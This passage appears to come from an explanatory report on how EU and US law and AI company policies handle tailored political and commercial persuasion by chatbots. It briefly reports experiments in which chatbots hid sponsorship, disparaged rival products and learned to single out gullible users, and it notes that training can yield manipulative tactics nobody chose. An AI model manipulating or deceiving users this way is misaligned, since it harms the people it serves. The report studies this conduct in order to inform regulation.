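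Parties can benefit in the same way without any candidate using special tactics. A study reported in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* found that chatbots gave a more coherent account of the Republicans' economic message than of the Democrats'. It suggested that models are more likely to reproduce a message coherently when a party repeats it consistently in its campaign material, official records and media coverage. A coherent account isn't necessarily persuasive, and the study didn't measure votes.

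This kind of influence is almost the opposite of Clogger's. The campaign publishes one message for everyone, never learns who asked about it, and gets no replies to train on. Any tailoring to the voter would come from the assistant, which may know a good deal about them from earlier chats. Only the company that runs the assistant has the audience, the personal data and the record of responses together. To use all three, a campaign would need the company's cooperation or a way to tamper with the model.

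## Laws and company rules on tailored persuasion

AI companies mostly refuse to help campaigns with tailored persuasion, and governments also have rules. But most lawmakers had ordinary ads and robocalls in mind, not a system that writes to each person and learns from the replies. Each rule therefore tends to cover only part of such a system: the personal data it uses, the message, the delivery, the feedback, or what it must disclose.

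### The EU regulation on political advertising

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) strictly limits the tailoring of political messages and has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers messages from parties and candidates unless they are purely private or commercial, and messages from anyone else that are designed to influence a vote. It also covers messages that a campaign produces in-house, so a party can't avoid the rules by running its own chatbot.

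Campaigns and platforms may use personal data to target or deliver online political ads only on three conditions. Whoever controls the data must have collected it from the person concerned. That person must have explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent. The targeting must not involve profiling with sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion or health.

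These conditions would rule out much of what Clogger does. It could not use profiles bought from data brokers. If a voter complained to it about a landlord, she would have supplied that fact herself, but the campaign would still need her consent to target her with it. If the system inferred from the complaint that she leaned left and chose messages on that basis, this would probably be illegal even with her consent.

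It is less clear whether a chatbot is targeting someone when it answers what they have just said. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, is still drafting guidelines on these limits. In March 2026 it invited companies, campaigners and researchers to comment. According to its *Report on stakeholder event on processing of personal data* (2026), participants found it hard to tell permissible personalisation from prohibited profiling. Several said that political targeting increasingly relies on values and on personality traits inferred from cues such as writing style, which a chatbot can observe in every conversation.

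Parties may write to their own members and subscribers without meeting the three conditions, but only if they don't use personal data to select who receives which message. A newsletter that an LLM rewrites for each subscriber would therefore lose the exemption.

The regulation also requires every political ad to carry a label naming its sponsor and disclosing any targeting. A fuller notice must give the cost, the groups targeted, the kinds of data used, and whether AI helped to target or deliver the ad. The regulation does not govern the content of ads, and it does not explicitly require disclosure that AI wrote the text or that other people received different wording.

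Learning from feedback is also mostly outside its scope. A system that learns which message to send to which voters is using a targeting technique. But a campaign could train its ad-writing model on pooled click rates, as Meta did with AdLlama, and send the resulting ads to everyone. The limits on targeting would not seem to apply, because the campaign would not be choosing recipients, though general data protection law might still restrict the training data.

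The European Commission opened a pilot of a public archive of online political ads on 12 October 2026, but using it is voluntary. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that the duties tied to the archive will begin only when it officially launches, on a date the Commission has yet to announce.

### What happened when Meta and Google left

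Meta stopped carrying political, electoral and social issue ads in the EU on 6 October 2025, four days before the regulation applied in full. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), the company called the requirements unworkable. It said it could either stop selling such ads or offer a product that worked for neither advertisers nor users and that regulators might still reject. Google also stopped selling political ads in the EU. Politicians can still post on both companies' services without paying.

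The commentary *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* (Dachwitz, 2026) argues that Meta and Google acted out of calculation. But smaller firms had similar complaints. Participants at the EDPB's event said that building separate consent systems was prohibitively expensive and that many publishers had found it easiest to stop carrying political ads. The law permits untargeted ads, so lawmakers may have expected platforms to offer those instead.

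Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) argues that the withdrawal of political ads hurt mainstream parties most. German political actors spent about €14 million on online ads in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75% of spending on the major platforms, and the Greens spent about ten times as much. In Saxony-Anhalt's September 2026 state election, every party's ad spending was effectively zero. Who Targets Me, which campaigns for transparency in political advertising, thinks the loss of ads probably helped shape the result.

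The spending figures show who lost the use of political ads, but not how many votes the ads had won. When Allcott and colleagues removed political ads from Americans' feeds for six weeks, they found no detectable effect on turnout or on opinions of Trump. A German state election may be different, but that experiment makes a large effect there less likely. Dachwitz (2026), in *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, thought the campaigns in eastern Germany had become more varied without the ads, but also more dependent on social media algorithms that reward populism.

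Who Targets Me is more convincing about transparency. Paid ads had named sponsors and appeared in public archives, while influencers and recommended posts mostly leave no such record. The withdrawal is also incomplete. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found that Irish politicians' ads were still running and reported that Meta rejects such ads when it learns of them.

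### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. In June 2026, Parliament approved changes that kept the Act's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

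The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a system breaks the ban in Article 5 only if it uses a prohibited technique, materially distorts someone's behaviour, and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm as a result. Two examples show how hard these conditions are to meet: the bookshop chatbot that hid its sponsors, and a campaign chatbot that introduces itself as an AI working for a candidate.

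**Technique.** The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Manipulative techniques exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation. According to DLA Piper (2025), the Commission's guidelines don't require any human intent to deceive. This matters for RL, which can produce a manipulative tactic that nobody chose. The bookshop chatbot would probably meet this condition, because it told readers that sponsored books suited their tastes when the software had picked those books at random. The campaign chatbot would not meet it as long as it was open and accurate, even if it appealed to emotion.

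Inaccurate claims complicate the second case. Under the guidelines, a system that misleads people through hallucination (making things up by mistake) does not break the ban if its provider has warned that this could happen. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' most persuasive set-up, 30% of claims were inaccurate. A campaign that knew its training led to inaccurate claims would find it harder to call them accidental.

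**Material distortion.** The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Promotion changed the choices of at least a third of the bookshop's customers, which is well beyond a minor influence. However, people chose sponsored books almost as often when the chatbot labelled them as sponsored. The seller could therefore argue that hiding the sponsorship made little difference, and a regulator might do better to focus on how the chatbot talked down the other books. The campaign chatbot might change votes, but changing someone's mind with accurate arguments does not impair their ability to make an informed decision.

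**Significant harm** can be physical, psychological or financial. Paying for a slightly less suitable e-book doesn't cause significant harm, but a chatbot that hid its sponsor while recommending a ruinous loan might. The guidelines take scale into account, but the effects on individuals must also be significant, so a small loss to each of a million customers would probably not be enough. Voting for a different candidate doesn't fit any of the three kinds of harm. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that political profiling could affect citizens significantly without causing significant harm.

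Article 5 therefore probably permits both chatbots. The bookshop's chatbot would still break EU consumer law, which treats hidden advertising as an unfair practice. Regulators need only show that a practice is likely to influence an average consumer's decision, and don't have to prove harm. Even that test is hard to apply to tailored messages, because a message written to exploit one person's weakness might not influence an average consumer.

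A separate part of Article 5 bans exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Williams and colleagues' model learned to pick out users who seemed gullible. Gullibility is not on that list, so a regulator would have to rely on the general ban.

Other EU rules fill some of the gaps. The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing any ad, commercial or political, based on profiling with sensitive data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) explain that the ban applies even where data protection law would otherwise allow the platform to process the data. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has also required chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious. That rule doesn't require them to reveal a goal or a sponsor.

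The AI Act also classes systems intended to influence people's votes as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and record-keeping. These duties would cover more of the feedback loop than any disclosure rule, but Fadilpašić (2026), in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*, reports that the penalties for high-risk systems are on hold.

### Calls, texts and deception in the United States

The EU restricts political targeting more tightly than commercial targeting. American law is closer to the reverse, because consumer protection law covers selling and the Constitution protects political speech.

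Federal law requires consent before anyone calls a mobile phone using an artificial voice. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that artificial voices include those generated by AI. A few weeks earlier, a robocall with a fake Joe Biden voice had urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the call, $6 million for falsifying the caller ID rather than for using AI. In 2025 the Supreme Court decided that courts need not follow the FCC's reading of this law, so they could now reject the ruling on AI voices.

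Texts are easier to send legally. The same law requires consent for texts from an autodialer, but in 2021 the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. A campaign that texts people from a voter list probably isn't using an autodialer. The law therefore did little to stop campaigns from texting more than a million Wisconsin voters with a chatbot set up to answer replies.

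No federal rule requires campaigns to label AI-made ads. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules on AI, saying its existing ban on fraudulently impersonating candidates applied regardless of the technology. More than half the states have passed laws on election deepfakes. These mostly cover realistic fakes of real people, often only in the period before an election, so they don't apply to a chatbot that argues in text.

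California's bot law, in force since 2019, comes closer to covering Clogger. It bans using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A chatbot posing as a volunteer could break this law, but one that discloses it is a bot complies, however much information it has about the voter. The law covers websites and apps, but may not cover text messages.

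For commercial chatbots, the main federal rule is the FTC's ban on deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. Leaving out an important fact can be enough, and the FTC doesn't have to prove significant harm. A shopping assistant that presents paid recommendations as neutral advice would probably break this rule. The rule is therefore much easier to apply to the bookshop than Article 5 is, but it covers only commerce. The FTC generally couldn't act against a campaign that misled a voter in the same way.

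### What AI companies forbid and test for

OpenAI's usage policies ban political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had a similar blanket ban until September 2025, when it narrowed the rule to allow more policy research and writing while still banning deceptive political uses and the targeting of voters. Anthropic's rule addresses tailoring more directly, but OpenAI's is easier to apply because any campaign chatbot breaks it. Neither policy applies to a campaign that runs an open model on its own computers.

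Companies also decide which dangers to test for before releasing a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, originally tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. A high rating would have blocked release until safeguards reduced the risk.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks covered by its safety framework. The revised framework covers risks that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be measurable and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its ban on using its tools for campaigning, and its investigations of misuse. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Fortune that the change seemed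 a mistake, given how persuasive the models were becoming.

Evidence from elections partly supports OpenAI's position, since a million campaign texts would win only a few dozen votes. But the company's alternatives to pre-release testing mostly take effect after a model is released, and its investigators can find misuse only on its own services. A pre-release test could reveal a large increase in persuasiveness over the previous model before anyone used the new one in a campaign.

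Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company said the change built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments are one example of how to test models for harmful manipulation.

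OpenAI's and Google's positions are closer than they seem. Both companies reserve these frameworks for severe harm, and a chatbot that nudged millions of people towards slightly worse purchases might not count under either. Both have also signed the EU's code of practice for the most capable models, published in July 2025. It requires developers to assess risks including harmful manipulation, and specifically mentions personalised targeting.

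### The free-speech objection

A law that limits how far chatbots may change people's minds could easily restrict good arguments. Presenting facts and evidence was the most effective strategy in Hackenburg and colleagues' opinion experiments, so such a law would apply partly to chatbots that inform people.

American courts would probably reject such a limit, and have already rejected narrower ones. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it violated free speech. An older case, *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), is closer to tailored persuasion. Vermont had restricted drug companies' use of pharmacy records to market drugs to doctors, because the records showed what each doctor prescribed. The Supreme Court ruled that this burdened the companies' speech, and that a state may not restrict speech for being too persuasive.

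Vermont's law limited the use of data without banning any particular argument. Supporters of the EU's regulation can likewise argue that it lets a party say whatever it likes, as long as the party doesn't use people's data without permission. The Vermont case suggests that this defence might fail in the United States. Disclosure rules have a better chance there, since the Supreme Court has upheld sponsor labels on political ads. But they may also have the least effect, because labels barely reduced persuasion in experiments. At the EDPB's event, one speaker cited internal research that also suggested labels do little.

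The objection applies in practice in Europe too. Meta's withdrawal stopped campaigns from buying even untargeted ads on its platforms, and some participants at the EDPB's event worried that citizens would hear less about local elections. Allcott and colleagues' results suggest that voters lose little on average when political ads disappear, but they also weaken the case for strict rules because they suggest that the ads were doing little harm.

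Banning deception raises fewer difficulties. Requiring disclosure of paid recommendations, for example, gives shoppers more information with which to judge them. The hardest case is an honest campaign chatbot that uses personal data to choose among true arguments. Whether that wrongs the voter depends on how one resolves the disagreement about manipulation described at the start, which no court can settle by checking facts.

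### Enforcing rules on messages that only one person sees

Platforms struggle to enforce their rules even against identical ads that anyone can look up. Before Hungary's election in April 2026, a Facebook page ran 121 political ads promoting five AI-generated videos. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) found that Meta removed individual ads but didn't appear to link them to each other. In 96% of observed cases, the page relaunched the same content by the next day. Researchers also reported 15 similar ads to Google, which removed none.

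If a campaign worded every message differently, there would be no repeated video to find. A public archive would not help much either. Publishing every chatbot conversation would expose what voters had said in private, and publishing only the chatbot's instructions would not show what it wrote to them.

The rules also cover some parts of the loop much better than others.

| Part of the loop | EU | United States |
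|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Consent for political targeting; no sensitive data in ad profiling | No general federal limit on campaigns |
| Message | Bans on harmful manipulation and unfair commercial practices | Ban on deception in commerce; state deepfake laws |
| Delivery | Same conditions as for political targeting | Consent for AI voice calls and autodialled texts |
| Feedback | General data protection law; high-risk duties on hold | No specific rule |
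| Disclosure | Sponsor, targeting and AI use | Ad sponsors; AI use in some states |

Regulators could open test accounts and talk to a chatbot themselves, but a system that treats people differently may never show a tester its worst behaviour. A random sample of real conversations would be better. To have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful conversation, the regulator needs:

conversations to read = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − share that are harmful)

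If 2% of conversations are harmful, as in one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, the regulator needs a random sample of 149 to have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful conversation. If one in 10,000 is harmful, it needs about 30,000. Software could read that many, but the experiment with live warnings found that detecting manipulation from text alone is unreliable.

European regulators can demand records. The political advertising regulation requires campaigns and platforms to document their targeting methods, and participants at the EDPB's event wanted records detailed enough to reconstruct a whole campaign. However, the European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concluded that the Digital Services Act had not yet made clear how well large platforms' protections against harmful advertising work.

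Experiments would be more useful evidence than transcripts because they can show how many choices a hidden sponsor changed. Companies that train chatbots on sales already run randomised comparisons to decide which version to keep. The political advertising regulation requires records of targeting mechanisms and parameters but doesn't explicitly require the results of these comparisons.
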